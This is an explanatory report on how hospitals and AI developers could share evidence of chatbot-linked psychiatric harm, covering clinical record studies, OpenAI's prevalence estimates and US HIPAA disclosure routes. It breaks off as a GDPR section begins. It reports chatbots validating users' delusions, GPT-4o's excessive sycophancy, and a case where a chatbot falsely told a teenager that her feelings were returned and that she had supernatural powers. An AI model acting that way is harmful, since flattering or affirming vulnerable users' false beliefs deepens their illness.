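# Sharing Evidence of AI-Caused Harm Between Hospitals and AI Developers While Protecting Patients

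## What hospitals and AI developers each know about harm from AI models

Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots, which are conversational AI products, such as ChatGPT, that companies offer to the public but do not sell as medical products. Psychiatrists have described a small number of patients who became deluded, manic or suicidal during long exchanges with a chatbot. The press calls the cases with delusions "AI psychosis", which is not an established diagnosis. According to the review *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), the evidence so far cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

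Hospitals treat patients whom AI models may have harmed, and they keep the medical records. AI developers, the companies that build and run the models, keep the chat logs, the stored text of users' conversations with them. Someone has to examine both to learn whether a model harmed a patient and what to change in the model. Both are highly private, so neither side can simply hand them over.

How hard this is depends a good deal on where the patient met the AI. Suppose a man talks to a chatbot on his own phone for three months and then arrives in an emergency department with delusions. The hospital has no contract with the developer and probably nobody there to call. The developer has no idea that he is in hospital. Things are different with a clinical AI tool, meaning AI that the hospital itself uses in care, such as software that drafts notes from a consultation. There a contract joins the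 hospital and the supplier, and the two can agree in advance what goes back to the supplier when the tool gets something wrong. (The patient-safety organisation ECRI has surveyed errors of this sort.)

Even with a contract, a supplier can misread the data it receives. MedCom's *Evaluering af Autonotar* (2025) describes a trial in which Danish general practitioners used a note-drafting program called Autonotar. The evaluators had 408 notes and could use 241 of them to measure time. Doctors got through the drafts they left unchanged much faster than the drafts they edited, which a supplier might well take for success. But the evaluators saw signs that in many cases doctors had not used the unchanged drafts at all, which suggests that the drafts were not good enough. Only the doctor knows whether an unchanged draft was good or went unused, but a supplier with a contract can ask. That isn't possible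 in the psychiatric cases, which come from chatbots that people used at home.

### What psychiatric records contain

Much of what hospitals know comes from one Danish study, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2026). The researchers searched 10,712,856 notes on 53,974 patients in the records of the Psychiatric Services of the Central Denmark Region, which serve about 1.4 million residents. The notes covered September 2022 to June 2025. The 22 search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings such as "ChatGBT". The researchers got the misspellings by asking ChatGPT how people mistype its name (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*).

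The search found 181 notes on 126 patients, or about one note in 59,000. Two of the researchers read these notes independently and resolved disagreements by consensus. They judged the notes on 38 patients compatible with harm from chatbot use. In 11 of the 38, the harm was that delusions worsened or hardened. Six cases involved suicidality or self-harm, including patients who had asked a chatbot about methods. Five patients with eating disorders had used chatbots to fixate on calories. A few others had worsened mania, or used chatbots compulsively to relieve intrusive thoughts from obsessive-compulsive disorder; the published table masks its smallest counts. The researchers also found 32 patients whose use seemed constructive (learning about their symptoms, informal talk therapy, company when lonely) and another 20 who used chatbots for practical tasks.

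"Compatible with harm" is necessarily a weak claim, because the notes contain only what patients mentioned and what staff thought worth typing. These patients might have got worse without any chatbot, and heavy use can be an early sign of an episode already under way. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, makes the comparison that one of his patients takes a lot of showers when manic, and nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. Summaries of the Danish work sometimes claim more than the notes can support. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter, for instance, writes in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* of 38 cases in which chatbot use "caused harm".

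The notes also don't give an incidence, the rate at which new cases arise. Dividing 38 by 53,974 gives 0.07%, but neither number is right for a rate. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the 38 are only those patients who happened to mention them and whose clinician recorded it in words that matched the search. The search would have missed a note that mentioned only Gemini or Replika. The denominator should be the number of patients who used chatbots, which nobody counted. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (2026), a study of people seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital, cites estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health, but these come from general-population surveys and samples of chatbot users. There are hardly any figures for patients. If even one in forty of the Danish patients had used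 a chatbot, there would be about 1,350 users, and the 126 in the notes would be fewer than a tenth of them.

The records are also biased toward overstating harm. A clinician has more reason to write down a patient's chatbot use when it seems to have done damage, so 38 out of 126 does not mean that chatbots harm 30% of the patients who use them. Harmful entries became more frequent over the study period, but Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. He still thinks the study caught only "the tip of the iceberg", as he put it in Aarhus University's *New research*. He is probably right that many cases were missed, though the study cannot show how many.

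Bergson and colleagues (2026) have since done a similar but narrower search at an American hospital. For *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, they searched Vanderbilt University Medical Center's records from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI keywords and kept the 73 patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters read the notes and classed 28 patients as having AI psychosis. Another 17 had neutral interactions with AI, and 28 had delusions about AI with no documented evidence that they had used a chatbot. Of the patients with AI psychosis, 60.7% were in their first psychotic episode. The raters judged that the chatbot was an "amplifier" that made existing symptoms worse in 64.3% of these cases, and rarely a "catalyst" that set off new ones.

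The Vanderbilt team published the study in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. The 28 patients were 0.013% of the 215,712 who had received mental health care there, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The 11 Danish patients with worsened delusions were 0.020% of the patients in the Danish study. The two percentages are only roughly comparable because the populations and definitions differ, but both hospitals found the problem to be rare in their notes. The Vanderbilt study is also limited because it covers one site and nobody has clinically validated its rating system.

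These numbers may also explain why psychiatrists disagree about what they are seeing. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Harvard teaching hospital, said he expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but it never came (Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026)). The Vanderbilt clinicians, by contrast, began their search because they had noticed a rise. They found 28 cases over 40 months, which is fewer than one a month in a very large medical centre, so some doctors there would notice them and others would not.

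Hospital records also miss everyone who never reaches a hospital. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, through an online form between August 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 95 came from the users themselves and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of clinicians coded the reports and found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 of them. In 50 of those, the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Social isolation appeared in 56.8% of all reports, relationship breakdown in 33.0% and job loss in 16.8%. Four of the second-hand reports described a death by suicide. Only 32.4% of the reports mentioned an earlier mental illness, which means many of these people would have had no previous contact with a psychiatric service like the Danish one.

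Everyone in this sample chose to report harm, so it cannot be used to estimate a rate either, and Morrin and colleagues present it as preliminary signal detection. No one verified the diagnoses. The raters' agreement on whether delusions were present was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The share of reports describing loss of insight, meaning that people no longer recognise that they are ill, was 37.9 percentage points higher among second-hand reports than among first-hand ones. This is roughly what one would expect, since people who have lost insight are badly placed to report it.

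In the interview-style study *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* (2026), Korean psychiatrists tended to describe light, bounded use as helpful and to connect heavy use and over-reliance with worse symptoms and disrupted treatment. One psychiatrist had a patient who asked ChatGPT to organise their feelings instead of offering comfort, and the patient improved. If intensity of use matters this much, hospitals are missing important information, because clinicians know only what patients tell them about their use, whereas the developer can count the messages.

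### What the developer can see

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.01% of messages contain such signs. It also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT also appear among 0.15% of weekly users. These categories overlap, so the percentages cannot be added to get a total.

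To get these figures, OpenAI first wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing what distress looks like in a conversation and how the model should respond. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. OpenAI then used a system that flags conversations to estimate how much of its real traffic met them. It warns that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the result a lot.

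Suppose that 700 of a million users, or 0.07%, show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the flagging system catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It would flag 630 users correctly and 999 wrongly. The developer would report a rate of 0.16%, more than double the true rate, and most of the flagged users would not have shown these signs. If engineers then halved the false-alarm rate, the reported figure would fall to 0.11% even though the users had not changed. OpenAI gave no error rates for its system, so outsiders cannot tell whether its 0.07% figure is too high or too low, or by how much.

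OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users but gave no new rates. Applying the October percentages to 900 million users gives about 630,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million with signs of suicidal planning. These estimates are crude because both the models and the users had changed since October.

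OpenAI's figure and the share of Danish psychiatric patients with apparent harm are both 0.07%, but only by coincidence. OpenAI's figure is the share of people whose messages contain certain signs in a single week, whatever the reason for those signs. The Danish figure is the share of patients whose notes over nearly three years suggest that a chatbot made them worse. A person with long-standing schizophrenia who tells ChatGPT about being followed would be included in OpenAI's figure even if the conversation only helped them.

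Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* found that the OpenAI employees who read disturbing conversations are a tiny group who cannot keep up with millions of messages. Even with unlimited time, they could not tell from the log whether a user who stopped writing had recovered, lost interest, switched to another company's chatbot, gone into hospital or died.

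### The outcome without the conversation

Hospitals have the opposite problem, because they know the outcome but have to guess what led to it. Of the 73 Vanderbilt patients, 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. They may never have used a chatbot, since people have long had delusions about new technology, or it may be that nobody asked them. Patients who do mention a chatbot may still withhold what they told it, a gap that the review *The Parallel Consultation* also describes.

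Clinicians who see a patient's conversations with a chatbot often do so by luck. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a London emergency department with total insomnia, confusion, grandiose delusions and hallucinations. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages with a chatbot, beginning three months earlier. The chatbot's messages falsely indicated that a romantic interest returned her feelings, and its replies to her questions about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and a week of cold symptoms, and the doctors investigated physical causes extensively. Without the phone, they would have had no reason to look at the chatbot.

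A chat log alone does not establish what caused a patient's illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026), a British case report of mania and psychosis following drug use, concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary one. It recommends asking patients which models they use, how often and for what. Because logs and medical records are both dated, researchers can compare them to check whether heavy use began before or after the sleeplessness and strange beliefs. This is the best available way to tell whether the use was a symptom of the illness or aggravated it, both of which Sarma considers possible. His group is inviting patients to contribute their logs for comparison with their health.

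Both sides have reasons not to share their information. Reiter notes that vendors treat usage data as commercially sensitive, while health providers must consider confidentiality and may also fear for their reputation or legal position. Lawsuits can bring information from both sides together, and a California court has combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding. But a lawsuit begins after the harm and covers only the people who sue.

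### What a developer could do with outcomes

The most direct use would be to test the flagging system. If a developer knew which of its users a hospital had treated for psychosis, it could look back and see what share of them the system had flagged beforehand. That share is the system's recall, at least for cases serious enough to reach a hospital. With recall *r* and false-alarm rate *a*, the developer can correct the raw share of flagged users, *f*, to estimate the true prevalence:

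$$p = \frac{f - a}{r - a}$$

In the invented example above, *f* is 0.1629%, *a* is 0.1% and *r* is 90%, and the formula gives back 0.07%. Hospitals can help estimate recall, *r*. They are much less help with *a*, because a flagged user who never turns up in a hospital may still have been ill. One hospital would also have too few patients to estimate recall precisely. If the system had flagged 21 of 28 patients like those at Vanderbilt, the estimate would be 75%, but the true value could lie between about 55% and 90%.

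Data on users' outcomes would also allow a fairer comparison of model versions, which OpenAI currently compares by their replies. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated grading found that the updated GPT-5 complied with the company's own guidelines 92% of the time, against 27% for the previous GPT-5. Clinicians who compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired answers from GPT-5 in similar conversations. Across the expert reviews, clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. These results may well reflect a real improvement, but they don't show whether fewer users ended up in hospital.

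Hospitals have tried to answer the same question by comparing when cases occurred with when models changed. Of Vanderbilt's 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, a model with a documented tendency to sycophancy, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. This timing suggests a link, but the period after the release makes up more than half of the study, and chatbot use was growing throughout. "ChatGPT" was also the matching keyword for only 53.6% of the patients, so for many of them the search did not identify the product. Morrin and colleagues found that the harms in their reports mostly began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and it also gave ChatGPT a memory that carried over from one chat to another. Dates alone cannot separate the effects of those two changes.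 If OpenAI knew who had fallen ill, it could separate them by looking up which version each person was using and whether memory was on.

Developers also have to decide when to step in. They can show a crisis line, move the conversation to a safer model, or alert someone the user has named in advance, a feature that OpenAI announced in February 2026. Acting too readily will alarm the families of people who are well, but waiting for an unmistakable statement may mean acting too late. Current models seem to err toward waiting. The company Mpathic tested six of them on 300 role-played conversations about suicide that clinicians had designed, and found that they mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or built up slowly (Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026)). Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*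 (2026) that risk rarely appears at a single tipping point; some users drift over days or weeks. To choose a threshold for that kind of drift, a developer needs to know when the crisis came, so that it can look back through the log and see which warning signs appeared early enough to act on.

### One patient in four kinds of data

How much of this is possible depends on the form in which the hospital shares its information. Anna Keller, an invented patient, is a 34-year-old teacher from Dayton, Ohio. She enters the hospital with psychosis on 14 March 2026, after four months of talking to a chatbot. She believes the chatbot has chosen her to redesign the city's water supply.

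| Kind of data | What the hospital would send | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | Anna Keller, her date of birth and email address; Dayton; admitted 14 March 2026; psychosis | Find her account and read the months before her admission |
| Pseudonymised | Patient 7F3K, aged 34; Dayton; admitted 14 March 2026; psychosis | Set the date against its model releases, and send the hospital questions about 7F3K |
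| Deidentified | Woman aged 34; Ohio; admitted in 2026; psychosis after heavy chatbot use | Study the course of the illness, without an exact date or an account |
| Aggregate | 14 patients admitted in 2026 with psychosis after heavy chatbot use | Follow the trend from year to year |

Pseudonymised data still describe one person, and anyone with the key can link the code 7F3K to Anna Keller. Deidentified data also describe one person, but meet the United States legal standard for removing identity. Aggregate data have no separate row for her and count her only as one of the 14. None of these entries includes the water supply. A developer would learn a lot from that detail, but a colleague or neighbour would recognise her from it at once, even without her name.

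Testing the flagging system and setting thresholds both require matching particular patients to particular logs, which the bottom two rows of the table do not allow. Monthly totals might be enough for a first comparison of model versions if many hospitals contributed. Removing identifying details can also prevent follow-up, as happened with the 185 reports. The Human Line Project removed those details before passing the reports to researchers at King's College London, and gave them no contact information. This protected people who had described painful experiences, but it left the researchers unable to ask when the harm began if a report omitted the date, as more than half did.

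## When United States law lets a hospital pass patient data to an AI developer

Anna Keller's psychiatrist in Dayton wants to tell the chatbot's developer what happened to her. With her email address and the date of her admission, the developer could find her four months of messages about the city's water supply and look for the point where the model should have stopped agreeing with her. Whether the hospital may send those details depends mainly on the federal privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The rule applies to hospitals, doctors, health insurers and the contractors that handle records for them, and it protects health information that could identify a patient. Section 164.502, published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, prohibits a hospital from disclosing such information unless the rule permits or requires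 it.

The rule requires only two kinds of disclosure. A hospital must give a patient her own record when she asks for it, and must open its files to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) when HHS investigates its compliance. Every other disclosure the rule allows is optional, so a cautious hospital can decline to make it.

The permissions that hospitals use every day, for treatment, payment and their own operations, don't cover Anna's case. Operations include the hospital's own quality improvement, and that of another provider or insurer that has also dealt with the patient, but not a developer's work to improve its chatbot.

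These provisions have hardly changed in 2025 and 2026. The latest amendment, from April 2024, concerned reproductive health care, and a federal court in Texas struck down most of it in June 2025. The recent changes have come from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose policy on chatbots determines whether hospitals can use one of the most useful routes for sharing data.

### With the patient's signature

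The simplest route is for Anna to sign a written authorisation. Section 164.508 then allows the hospital to send the developer whatever the form describes, including her name and the email address of her account. The usual duty to send only the minimum necessary does not apply. The form must identify the information, the sender, the recipient and each purpose, and include an expiry date or event and a dated signature. It must also explain in plain language that she can revoke it in writing, that her treatment does not depend on signing, and that the developer may pass on what it receives, after which the rule may no longer protect that information.

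Her illness complicates asking for her authorisation. In March she believes the chatbot has chosen her, so she might sign gladly because of the delusion, or refuse because she thinks the hospital wants to take the chatbot away. State law determines whether she has the capacity to consent, and a relative can sign for her only if state law gives that relative authority over her health care decisions. The sensible course is to ask her again when she is better. But a patient who never accepts that she was ill is unlikely to sign, so a collection of authorised cases would over-represent people who recovered.

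Anna can also request her record and send the discharge summary and the chats to the developer herself. She doesn't need the form for this, because HIPAA does not bind patients.

### Telling a public agency, or acting in an emergency

If Anna doesn't sign, the hospital may still report to a public health authority. The eCFR's *§ 164.512 Uses and disclosures* permits disclosure, without the patient's agreement, to an authority with legal power to collect information for preventing disease, injury or disability, such as the Ohio Department of Health. A body that does public health work under contract with such an agency also counts, so a university or a non-profit organisation could qualify. The hospital may include Anna's name if the authority needs it, and may reasonably rely on an official's assurance that the request is no broader than necessary.

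A developer is not a public health authority, so this route gets the evidence only as far as a public health agency. The agency would then have to decide to pass it on, under whatever confidentiality law governs the agency. There is also no obvious office to receive such a report. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the reporting duties specific to AI as of May 2026. The American duties it lists, in California and New York, cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model, so they would not cover one teacher with delusions. Still, HIPAA would not stop a state health department from using its surveillance powers to start collecting chatbot cases, and hospitals could then report without asking each patient.

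Section 164.512(j) is a narrower permission that could let a hospital disclose information directly to the developer. It covers information that the hospital believes, in good faith, is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to someone's health or safety. The recipient must be reasonably able to do something about the threat. If Anna left the ward and was asking the chatbot how to kill herself, a developer that can identify and restrict her account might well qualify as a recipient. The argument is much weaker while she is safe in the hospital, and it fails for last year's cases.

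A hospital may also disclose patient data in a lawsuit. If Anna sues, the developer's lawyers can subpoena her records. The hospital may comply without a court order if it receives assurance either that Anna has had notice and a chance to object, or that the lawyers have sought a protective order. The protective order must bar any use of the records outside the case and require their return or destruction afterwards. Such an order would let the company's lawyers learn what happened to Anna, but its engineers could not use the records to fix the model.

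### Why the FDA route usually excludes chatbots

When a pacemaker fails, the hospital can tell its manufacturer. Section 164.512(b) lets hospitals disclose patient data to a company under FDA jurisdiction about an FDA-regulated product that the company is responsible for. The permitted purposes include collecting reports of adverse events, carrying out recalls and monitoring a product after it goes on sale. The hospital doesn't need the patient's signature or a review board's approval. It also doesn't have to prove that the product caused the harm, since HHS (2002) advises that hospitals may disclose the minimum information reasonably necessary to report *suspected* adverse events. If this rule covered chatbots, a hospital could report a case like Anna's to the developer even though nobody can yet say whether the chatbot made her ill.

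It covers a chatbot only if the chatbot is a product that the FDA regulates, which in practice means a medical device. The statute defines a device by its intended use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The relevant intent is the company's, as shown by its claims and by how it designs and distributes the product. The law firm Mintz (2023) explains that, after the FDA revised its definition of intended use in 2021, a company's knowledge that people use a product for an unapproved medical purpose is generally not enough by itself to establish that intent. OpenAI can therefore publish estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis without turning ChatGPT into a device.

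A company's wording can also affect whether its product counts as a medical device. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* that the companion chatbot Replika can offer to "calm anxiety" without claiming to treat a diagnosable condition, and so pass as a general wellness product. The research institute Data & Society objected to this in its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). Its researchers had found that language models regularly serve as mental health tools whatever their developers call them, and the institute argued that many developers deliberately choose the wellness label to avoid device status.

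Some lawyers think part of the market already meets the legal definition of a medical device. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, argues that health chatbots such as ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, meet the definition, and that the FDA has jurisdiction over any product that does, whether or not the company has applied for approval. If that is right, hospitals can already report harm from those products to their developers. But according to Law360, courts have not yet dealt extensively with when a chatbot is a device rather than a wellness product. A hospital that relied on the argument would be taking a real risk. If the argument turned out to be wrong, the hospital would have disclosed a psychiatric record unlawfully, and a developer that has always denied making a medical device would be unlikely to support the hospital.

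The FDA's recent work has left this gap open:

- In November 2025 its advisers met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records the chair's clarification that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools.
- In January 2026 it revised two guidance documents that bear on wearables and AI chatbots. The law firm Foley reads them, in *Digital Health Policy*, as a sign that the FDA means to relax its restrictions on low-risk products.
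- In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper leaves open which functions make software a device, and formal policy could be months or years away.

The FDA states on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is for discussion only and is not meant to propose or carry out any policy change. The comment period closed on 19 October. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that patients, providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments.

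The route does work for AI products that the FDA has cleared. In June 2026, UpDoc announced clearance for what it describes as the first medical software to use language models that deal directly with patients, the law firm McGuireWoods reports. A hospital could tell UpDoc about a patient harmed by the software. Covington notes that for such products, the FDA expects the device manufacturer to evaluate the finished device and does not evaluate the underlying model by itself. The hospital would therefore normally contact the company responsible for the device, and a separate developer of the underlying model would have to learn of the problem from that company. As of May 2026, no chatbot had FDA approval to diagnose, treat or cure a mental disorder, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

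### Research without the patient's consent

A hospital may disclose identifiable records for research without patients' authorisation if an institutional review board (a committee that checks the ethics of studies on people) or a similar privacy board approves a waiver. This rule, section 164.512(i), applies whoever pays for the research, so a developer could fund the study and receive the records. The board must find that the risk to privacy is minimal, and that the researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver or without the identifiable information. The minimal-risk finding requires a plan to protect the identifiers, a plan to destroy them as early as possible, and written assurances against reuse.

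A search through 200,000 records for a few dozen cases is a good candidate for meeting those conditions, since researchers could not practically ask 200,000 people for permission first. If the plan is instead to match 28 known patients to their chatbot accounts, the board can reasonably reply that the researchers should ask those patients. It may also doubt that the risk is minimal when the company receiving a patient's diagnosis already holds her most private conversations.

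The work must also be research, which the rule defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A study of which warning signs come before a psychotic episode would qualify, but adjusting one company's filter because of Anna's case would not. The assurances against reuse would also keep the study's records from the product team.

The hospital doesn't need a waiver in two situations. The first is when a researcher reads records to prepare a study and no protected information leaves the hospital. A developer's scientist could therefore learn on site how many relevant cases a hospital has. The second is research on patients who have died. HIPAA protects their records for 50 years after death, but a researcher only has to state that the study concerns the dead and needs their information, and to document the deaths if the hospital asks. The provision does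 not require the family's agreement. A developer's researchers could thus obtain the record of a patient who died by suicide with fewer formalities than the record of a patient who survived.

### Dates without names

The limited data set is probably the best route that does not need the patient's signature. Section 164.514 of the eCFR, *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, lists 16 kinds of direct identifier that the hospital must remove, including names, email addresses, and medical record and account numbers. The hospital may keep full dates and the patient's town and zip code, so the pseudonymised entry for Anna would qualify. The list does not exclude the detail about the water supply, but the hospital could include it only if the purpose of the disclosure required it.

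To receive a limited data set, the developer must sign a data use agreement, a contract that limits who may use the data and for what. The purpose must be research, public health or health care operations. HIPAA does not require the patient's authorisation or a board's waiver, and any kind of company can receive the data. But the agreement must forbid the recipient to identify or contact the patients, so the developer would break it by searching its accounts for a woman in Dayton who stopped writing on 14 March. A limited data set can therefore help the developer compare model versions, but the developer can't use it to find out whether its flagging system caught Anna.

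HIPAA doesn't apply at all to deidentified data. To deidentify the data, the hospital can either remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, including every date more exact than a year, or have a qualified expert determine that the risk of re-identification is very small. The hospital may then give the data to anyone, for any purpose, with no agreement from Anna or the recipient. It may attach a code so that it can find her record again, as long as the code isn't derived from information about her and the hospital doesn't disclose how to reverse it. This time the hospital probably has to remove the mention of the water supply, since the 18 kinds include any other unique identifying characteristic.

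### When the hospital itself uses the AI

If the hospital's note-drafting tool wrote during Anna's stay that she had no thoughts of suicide, when she had just described some, and her doctor corrected the draft, the tool's vendor may already lawfully hold the recording, the faulty draft and the correction. This is because the vendor is the hospital's business associate, a company that handles protected information on the hospital's behalf. The definition, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, includes subcontractors, so if the vendor built its tool on another company's model and sends patient data to that company, the model's developer becomes a business associate too.

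The contract between the hospital and the vendor determines how the vendor can use information about the error. Section 164.504 limits the vendor to uses that would be lawful for the hospital itself. As exceptions, the contract may let the vendor use the information for its own "proper management and administration" and combine data from several hospitals to produce analyses for their operations. Under such a contract, the vendor can trace the mistake, repair the tool for the hospital, and tell all its customers how their error rates compare.

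It is less clear whether the vendor may use the data to improve the product for future customers, because the section does not mention product development. A vendor might call this management and administration, but that phrase is a weak justification for training a commercial model on psychiatric consultations. The contract must also require the vendor to return or destroy the data when the contract ends, where feasible, and the vendor cannot return a record that has gone into training a model. A better solution is a clause that lets the vendor deidentify error data and keep the result. Without that clause, the vendor is not allowed to deidentify the data for its own use.

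A hospital that already has such a contract with a chatbot's developer can't use it to report Anna's conversations at home. The contract covers work the developer does for the hospital, such as drafting notes, and those conversations were not part of that work. The hospital could perhaps hire the developer to investigate chatbot cases as part of the hospital's own quality work. But the developer would then have to use the records for the hospital's purposes rather than its own, which largely defeats the purpose of sharing them.

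### Records with stricter protection

Psychotherapy notes are a therapist's notes on what a patient said in counselling, kept apart from the rest of the record. They may well contain the best account of what the chatbot told Anna. Section 164.508 requires an authorisation for nearly every disclosure of these notes, and the hospital can't combine it with the authorisation for her other records. The few exceptions include imminent threats but not the public health, FDA or research routes. Summaries of diagnosis, symptoms and progress do not count as psychotherapy notes, so most of what a hospital writes about a patient like Anna falls under the ordinary rules.

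A separate federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, protects patient records from federally assisted addiction treatment programmes. It normally doesn't cover an emergency doctor's note that a patient had taken amphetamines. Without the patient's written consent, a programme may give public health authorities only deidentified records, although research has a separate exception. HHS amended the regulation in 2024 to bring it closer to HIPAA, and programmes had to comply by 16 February 2026. A hospital studying psychosis in people who used both drugs and chatbots would have to sort its records by where the treatment took place.

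HIPAA leaves stricter state privacy laws in force. Ohio has a separate confidentiality statute for psychiatric hospitalisation, so the Dayton hospital would also have to check each route against that statute.

Section 164.502 forbids a hospital from selling identifiable patient data unless the patient's authorisation states that the hospital is being paid. A sale includes any exchange of the data for something of value from the developer, whether received directly or indirectly, so a free software licence could count. Disclosures for public health are exempt, and a hospital may charge a reasonable fee for preparing and sending data for research. Hospitals may sell deidentified data.

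### What binds the developer afterwards

HIPAA still applies to data that a hospital passes to a business associate, and HHS can penalise the associate for misusing them. It does not protect Anna's record once a chatbot developer has received it under a form she signed. A developer that receives a limited data set is bound by contract, through its agreement with the hospital. If the hospital learns of a pattern of violations that it can't end, it must stop sending the data and report the problem to HHS, but HHS has no direct authority over a recipient that HIPAA doesn't cover.

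The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a developer that misuses patient data, under its power over unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC alleged that it had shared users' health data with advertisers despite promising to keep the data private. A developer that accepted Anna's record for safety testing and then used it for advertising would risk similar action. However, the FTC generally acts after the harm is done, and Anna herself could not sue under the FTC Act or HIPAA. The FTC's rule on breaches of personal health records held outside HIPAA probably wouldn't cover a developer's research file on Anna, because the rule applies to records kept for the individual's own use.

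A few states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act gives people a right to have companies delete their health data, requires consent for most sharing, and allows private lawsuits. Nevada has a similar law but doesn't allow private lawsuits. Anna, who lives in Dayton, probably can't make the developer delete her record after she signs it over, but she could if she lived in Seattle. California prohibits re-identifying deidentified patient data, and requires contracts that sell or license such data to repeat the prohibition when either party does business in the state. That covers OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both based in San Francisco.

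Few patients are likely to know any of this. Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support, and found that participants mistakenly believed HIPAA protected their chats as it would protect a conversation with a licensed therapist. Anna's delusion is described in two sets of records that fall under different laws. The hospital needs one of the permissions below to show its notes to the developer, but the developer already has her own account of the delusion, which HIPAA mostly does not cover.

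| Route | Who must agree | What detail may move | Does a chatbot developer qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written authorisation | The patient or her legal representative | Whatever the form describes, including her name | Yes |
| Public health authority | The hospital | The minimum the authority needs, including names | No, the authority would have to pass it on |
| Serious and imminent threat | The hospital, in good faith | What is necessary to prevent the harm | Rarely, and only if it can act in time |
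| Subpoena in a lawsuit | The hospital, after notice to the patient or a request for a protective order | Records the subpoena covers | Yes, but a protective order would confine use to the case |
| Company responsible for an FDA-regulated product | The hospital | The minimum needed to report a suspected harm | Usually not, because its product is not a regulated device |
| Research with a waiver | A review board or privacy board, and the hospital | Identifiable records that the study needs | Yes, for genuine research |
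| Limited data set | The hospital and the developer, in a data use agreement | Full dates, town and age, but no names or account numbers | Yes, for research or public health, without identifying patients |
| Deidentified data | The hospital | State, year and age under the list method; sometimes more with an expert's approval | Yes |
| Business associate contract | The hospital and the vendor | What the vendor needs for its service | Only for a tool that it runs for the hospital |

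## When European and British law lets a hospital pass patient data to an AI developer

Suppose that Anna Keller teaches in Aarhus, Denmark, instead of Dayton. Her psychiatrist wants to tell the developer how her delusion about the water supply grew over four months of using its chatbot. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data throughout the European Union, binds both the hospital that sends her record and the developer that receives it. HIPAA's protection, by contrast, mostly ends once the record leaves the hospital. Under the GDPR, the developer would normally have to tell Anna that it had received her record, and she could sue for compensation if it harmed her by breaking the regulation.

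The hospital and the developer each need two legal grounds to use patient data. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six lawful bases for using any personal data, including consent, a task in the public interest, and a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests do not override. Article 9 bans the use of health data, along with data on matters such as religion and sexual orientation, unless one of ten exceptions applies. These kinds of data get extra protection because they can expose people to discrimination and other serious harm.

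The second condition is usually harder for a chatbot developer to meet. Making a product safer is a legitimate interest, so the developer may well have a basis under Article 6, but Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interests. The exceptions most likely to help are explicit consent, public health and scientific research.

### Explicit consent

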